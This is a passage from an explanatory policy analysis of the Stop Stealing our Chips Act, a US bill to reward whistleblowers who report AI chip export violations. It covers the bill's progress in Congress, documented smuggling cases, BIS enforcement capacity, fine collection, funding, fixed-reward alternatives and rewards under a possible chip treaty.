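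The ban on retaliation would probably not protect someone employed outside the United States, since neither version clearly extends it abroad. Informants in China would still face prison under Chinese secrecy and espionage laws.

### Where the bill stands

The Senate passed its bill by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026, meaning no senator objected and no vote was needed. The bill then went to the House, where the wtfvote.us bill-tracking page *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists it as "held at the desk," waiting for the House to act.

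The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved its own version with an amendment on April 22, by 43 votes to 1, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In mid-July, Modern Action, another tracking site, still listed that vote as the latest action on the House bill.

Kean also tried to attach the bill to the defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Kean offered in June, contains a revised version that gives BIS 180 days to open the program and no longer excludes people on the Entity List. Offering an amendment does not add it to the bill, because the House Rules Committee chooses which amendments the House can consider. House Republicans (2026) announced in July that the House had passed its defense bill.

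House and Senate leaders have since agreed to add three other chip bills to the final defense package. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

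The whistleblower bill is not one of the three. The leaders had not released the final text of the defense package, so they could still add the bill to it, but nothing suggests they have. The House could also pass the Senate's version as a standalone bill. If neither happens before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

### Supporters and critics

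Warner and Rounds argue that BIS needs information from insiders because China obtains American chips through hidden networks. Warner's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that have each handled transactions of more than $100 million.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has made the most detailed case for the program. Its paper *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, published before the Senate vote, notes that analysts at the Center for a New American Security and American Compass have recommended such a program, as has the US-China Commission, which advises Congress. Grunewald also works at IAPS, so the two sets of arguments are not independent.

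Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, supported the package of bills that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April, according to the select committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

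Chip companies have directed most of their public opposition at other bills. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two companies also lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the defense bill's limits on sales to China.

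Other critics object to tighter controls in general. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) for a defense bill without chip rules that could harm the industry. The Chinese government denounced the three measures that Congress was considering for the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A person could accept these objections and still support the whistleblower bill, because it would not restrict any sale that is legal today.

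The objections that apply to this bill are common to award programs. Employees might make false accusations or bypass their company's internal channels, and companies might have to spend more on compliance. According to IAPS, the Semiconductor Industry Association has said that its members already let employees report diversion anonymously inside the company, but has not named the companies that do. These internal reports are of little use when managers approved the sale.

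### Five claims behind the bill

The case for the bill depends on five claims:

1. People in the chip supply chain know about diversion.
2. Money would persuade some of them to report it.
3. BIS can act on their reports.
4. The government can fine the violator and collect the money.
5. The fines would pay for the program.

### What people in the supply chain know

Chip smuggling is common enough that many people must have seen some of it. IAPS estimates that smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips, worth billions of dollars, into China, but the number is uncertain because nobody can count the shipments that succeeded. Reporters documented three cases in 2024 totaling nearly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $230 million, according to Grunewald. Another case involved about $300 million in servers that reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical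 company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at the Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Such shipments are hard to hide from everyone who handles them. Two thousand chips fill about 250 ordinary AI servers, which people have to order, insure, ship, install and repair. A salesperson may know that the customer's office is empty, and a data center technician may notice that servers on the inventory never arrived. In early 2025, Singapore's police arrested three people over $390 million in AI servers after an anonymous tip, according to IAPS.

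The best-known violation is weaker evidence for this claim. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, produced more than 2.9 million AI chip dies that Huawei obtained through front companies. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits, and these were enough for more than a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. US export controls can apply to chips made in a Taiwanese factory because the factory relies on American technology.

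TechInsights, an independent research firm, exposed the scheme, rather than an insider. It took apart a Huawei processor and found that TSMC appeared to have made it. TechInsights told TSMC, which reported the matter to US authorities, but by then millions of dies had gone to China.

The case shows how much BIS misses, as supporters say, but it also shows that a huge violation can continue without anyone at the supplier reporting it. If TSMC's staff believed the front company's story, as they may have, no award could have led them to report the violation. The people who certainly knew worked for Huawei or its front companies, and many of them were probably in China, where reporting would have been most dangerous.

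IAPS says the discovery could have earned a $300 million award, which is 30 percent of the roughly $1 billion fine TSMC could face. But the bill pays only individuals, and TechInsights is a company, so one of its engineers would have had to report the discovery to BIS. The engineer would also have had to do so before TSMC did, because information BIS already has from someone else does not count as original. Still, the chance of even a 10 percent award, or $100 million, would give independent researchers a strong reason to take apart more chips.

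### Whether money would persuade them

Experiments and studies of other award programs suggest that money encourages people to report violations, though most of that evidence comes from American workplaces. A report of a $100 million chip shipment could earn $20 million to $60 million if the government imposed the maximum civil penalty of twice the transaction's value.

A warehouse worker in Johor would weigh that sum against the chance of receiving it. Grunewald argues that few insiders will risk their careers if they expect to wait a decade, and that slow decisions have weakened other programs. The 60-day review would help at the beginning, but the Senate removed the only deadline for finishing an investigation. The word "may" would make the award even less certain.

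The tipster in Singapore apparently came forward without any promise of an American award, which suggests that some people will report smuggling for other reasons. BIS would therefore pay some awards to people who would have reported anyway. The program would still be worth that cost if it attracted enough additional tips.

### What BIS can do with a tip

BIS has few people for the amount of trade it polices. Its budget for fiscal year 2025 was $191 million, less than the value of some individual smuggling cases. In June 2025, Grunewald reported that one export control officer was responsible for inspections and investigations across all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Singapore and Malaysia.

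BIS's capacity has begun to grow. According to IAPS, Congress increased the bureau's funding by 23 percent for fiscal year 2026, to roughly $235 million, and BIS planned to hire more agents. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved separate bills to station more officers abroad and modernize BIS's computer systems. These changes would help with ordinary investigations as well as tips.

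IAPS argues that insiders' tips would be useful even if BIS already has more leads than it can investigate, because they would be better than its current leads. That is plausible because an insider can supply evidence that shipping records lack. BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without proof that the company knew about the violation, although the law does not require such proof for a civil penalty. An internal email showing that a sales manager knew the customer's data center was fake could provide that proof and let BIS pursue a lead it had abandoned.

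But the Senate bill would also create work for BIS, which would have to review every report within 60 days and investigate every credible one, no matter how small the shipment. If 1,000 reports arrived in a year and each took a day to check, the work would occupy four or five employees full time. BIS could bar people who repeatedly sent reports that were not credible, which should stop anyone from sending thousands of reports, as two people have done at the SEC. A better rule might let BIS set aside minor cases when a large diversion was under way.

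Tracking technology may change which tips BIS needs. The Chip Security Act would require companies to monitor where exported chips are, and Nvidia has said it will require many of its cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can track processors for government audits, as Faisal reported. A location signal could show that a server had left Malaysia, but BIS would still need someone to explain who moved it, who paid and whether the supplier knew.

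### Collecting the fine

An award is a share of the money collected, so a whistleblower whose accurate tip stops a shipment can still receive nothing if the United States cannot collect any money from the company that broke the law.

Suppose a small reseller in Kuala Lumpur buys 2,000 AI chips for $50 million, or $25,000 each. It tells its American supplier that the chips will stay in Malaysia, then ships them to China. A clerk reports the shipment, and BIS imposes the maximum fine of $100 million. By then the owner has emptied the company's bank accounts and closed the office. The clerk receives no award because the government can't collect any of the fine.

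The tip might still have helped Malaysian customs stop a second shipment of 2,000 chips and led BIS to warn other suppliers about the owner, but neither result would produce an award. If investigators found $400,000 in an account in New York, the clerk could receive between $40,000 and $120,000. The House bill would allow the same payment, because its $1 million threshold applies to the fine that BIS imposes, not the amount it collects.

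If the clerk also had emails showing that a sales director at the American supplier knew about the plan, and BIS fined the supplier $100 million and the supplier paid, the award would be between $10 million and $30 million. The clerk would have taken almost the same risk and exposed the same shipment as before, but this time a company with money would have paid a fine.

If q is the chance that a tip leads to a fine, s the whistleblower's share, c the part of the fine that the government collects and F the fine itself, the expected award is:

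q × s × c × F

The tip about the American supplier has an expected value of $1 million, assuming a 10 percent chance of success and the minimum share. The tip about the reseller has an expected value of zero even if success is certain, because c is zero. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a bill to increase civil penalties under ECRA, but a larger fine would not help the clerk.

How often the government could collect fines depends on who breaks the rules. IAPS acknowledges that AI chip smuggling often seems to involve small resellers in places like Singapore and Malaysia, that fining these resellers may require a foreign government's help, and that they may be unable to pay. It argues that the program could still work because the main server makers and distributors are usually headquartered in the United States, and many foreign companies own assets or do business there.

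A foreign company that needs American goods or customers badly enough has reason to pay a US fine even if US courts cannot easily reach it. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, paid a $1 billion penalty in 2018 so that it could buy American parts again after BIS had cut off its supply. TSMC would also have strong reason to pay, because it depends on American customers and has factories in Arizona.

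IAPS also cites the many penalties BIS already collects. That evidence is weaker than it looks because the record mostly covers companies BIS could find and punish, and largely omits resellers that disappeared. The program's value depends heavily on how much of the chip trade passes through companies that could pay a large fine, but nobody has published an estimate of that share.

Tying awards to collected fines would encourage people to look for evidence against large suppliers. Much of that effect would be good, because suppliers would have more reason to check their customers. But a supplier deceived by a clever reseller may have done little wrong, and tips about that kind of smuggling would remain unpaid no matter how many suppliers improved their checks.

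BIS could reduce the problem by making risky resellers pay a deposit before they receive controlled chips. A 10 percent deposit on the Malaysian order would have been $5 million. If the reseller forfeited the deposit as part of its fine, an award of 10 to 30 percent would be $500,000 to $1.5 million. Deposits would tie up honest companies' money, so BIS would do better to require them only from new resellers or those without substantial assets. The bill does not provide for deposits.

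### Whether the fines would pay for the program

The bill would create an Export Compliance Accountability Fund to pay for awards, the staff who review and investigate tips, and the website. According to IAPS, BIS has collected a median of $29 million a year in civil and criminal penalties since fiscal year 2011, with annual totals ranging from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion. IAPS argues that this income would let the program grow within one or two years.

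Most of that money would never enter the fund. Under both versions of the bill, the fund would receive fines only from cases that began because of a whistleblower's information or depend on it. Seagate's $300 million penalty would have added nothing unless its case had met that condition. The fund would therefore be empty until BIS had received a tip, completed an investigation and collected a fine.

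The Senate bill deals with this by making BIS cover the initial costs from its existing budget. The program therefore needs no new appropriation, but BIS would have to take money from other work at first.

The program could probably pay for itself in the long run. FinCEN expects to spend less than $2 million a year running its own program. If BIS spent $2 million a year on administration and another $5 million on investigators, tips would have to produce only $10 million a year in fines to cover the cost, even if every whistleblower received 30 percent. One case against a large supplier could cover the program's costs for a decade. But the fines would have to come from violations BIS would otherwise have missed, or the program would be spending money the Treasury would have received anyway.

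Criminal fines under ECRA appear to count toward awards but might not go into the fund. The fund receives only fines from cases that the Commerce Department brings, and the Justice Department handles prosecutions. The Senate bill changes the law on the Crime Victims Fund so that criminal fines can go to the new fund, but another clause excludes any money due to the Crime Victims Fund, which makes the provisions circular. If a court fined an exporter $100 million, the whistleblower might have a claim to $10 million or more that the fund could not pay.

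Once BIS has paid all outstanding awards, it could spend what remains in the fund on export enforcement in general. IAPS warns that this could tempt BIS to seek unjustified penalties to raise money, and recommends limiting the fund to awards and the program's core costs. The recommendation is sensible, although it would deny BIS money for officers who could follow up on tips. Congress could provide that money through BIS's regular budget, where the amount would not depend on how many companies BIS fined.

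### A fixed reward for verified information

The government could avoid the collection problem by paying a set amount for information it has checked and used. The State Department's Rewards for Justice program already offers up to $15 million for information that disrupts the finances of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Like awards under the Justice Department's new program for fraud tips, these rewards do not depend on anyone paying a fine.

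BIS might pay $250,000 for information that lets officials find or stop a shipment of at least 500 controlled chips. The table compares this hypothetical reward with awards under the bill.

| Case | Fine | Amount collected | Award under the bill | Fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller disappears | $100 million | $0 | $0 | $250,000 |
| Reseller leaves $400,000 in a US account | $100 million | $400,000 | $40,000 to $120,000 | $250,000 |
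| Large US supplier pays in full | $100 million | $100 million | $10 million to $30 million | $250,000 |

A clerk in Kuala Lumpur might prefer $250,000 within a few months to a small chance of millions after several years. A vice president at an American server maker probably would not, because losing the job could cost far more than that. BIS could appeal to both people by offering both kinds of reward, and subtract the fixed payment from any percentage award that followed.

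Fixed rewards are easier to abuse than percentage awards. Under a percentage program, Grunewald points out, partners who staged a violation and reported it would lose money because their fine would be larger than the award. A whistleblower could profit by causing someone else, such as an employer, to break the rules, but Grunewald considers that extremely unlikely. With a fixed reward, two partners could smuggle chips through a shell company, sell them in China and report the shipment. If the shell company never paid its fine, they could profit from both the sale and the reward.

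BIS could prevent this by paying the full reward only when officials recover or stop the chips, and by keeping the reward far below the chips' value. The partners would then lose far more than they gained, for example $50 million in chips for a $250,000 reward. BIS could pay a smaller amount for information about a shipment that had already reached China, after checking who was behind the shipment.

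Many of these cases would produce no fine, so the rewards would also need another source of funding. Paying fifty rewards of $250,000 each year would cost $12.5 million. BIS's ordinary penalties would cover that in a typical year if Congress let BIS keep them, but in its worst recent year they would have covered only nine rewards. A regular appropriation would be more reliable. It would cost taxpayers money, which the bill's sponsors have promised to avoid, but stopping 2,000 chips is just as valuable when the smuggler can't pay a fine.

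### Awards under an international agreement

The same question would become harder if governments agreed to limit AI chips. A treaty might require each country to declare where its advanced chips are and to accept a limit on how many a single data center can hold. An employee who knew about an undeclared data center would be the kind of witness the other countries needed.

If a private company hid the chips from its own government, the American model could work with few changes. Each country could make the violation an offense under its own law, fine the company and pay the employee who reported it a share of the fine. The United States would need a new statute, because a company in Texas that installs undeclared chips has not exported anything, so the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would not apply.

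A government that itself broke the agreement would not fine its own ministry, and international bodies generally have no power to fine a state. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The information was very valuable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but the agency could not have paid for it with a share of a fine because no one had fined Iran.

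Treaty members would have to finance rewards in advance. They could contribute to a common fund, as countries do to the International Atomic Energy Agency's budget, but a government that feared exposure might stop paying. A small fee on each advanced chip would be harder to withhold if the few companies that make these chips collected it. A fee of 0.1 percent on a $25,000 chip is $25, so a million chips would raise $25 million, enough for 100 rewards of $250,000.

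Data center owners could also pay deposits that they would lose if inspectors found undeclared chips. Deposits would fund awards and discourage cheating, but they would work better against companies than against governments, which might consider a secret data center worth almost any price.

The reward should depend on what inspectors find, since a treaty body would have no court judgment to rely on. An informant might receive part of the money when the information justified an inspection and the rest when inspectors confirmed that the chips were there. But a country hiding a data center might refuse to admit inspectors. The informant would then lose the second payment unless the treaty treated an unjustified refusal as confirmation.

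Money alone would rarely be enough for someone who exposed their own government. They would also need a way to leave with their family and the right to live in another country, and neither version of the American bill offers that. Members of a treaty could promise residence permits with the reward, which would cost them little and might persuade an engineer who would not come forward for $250,000 alone.
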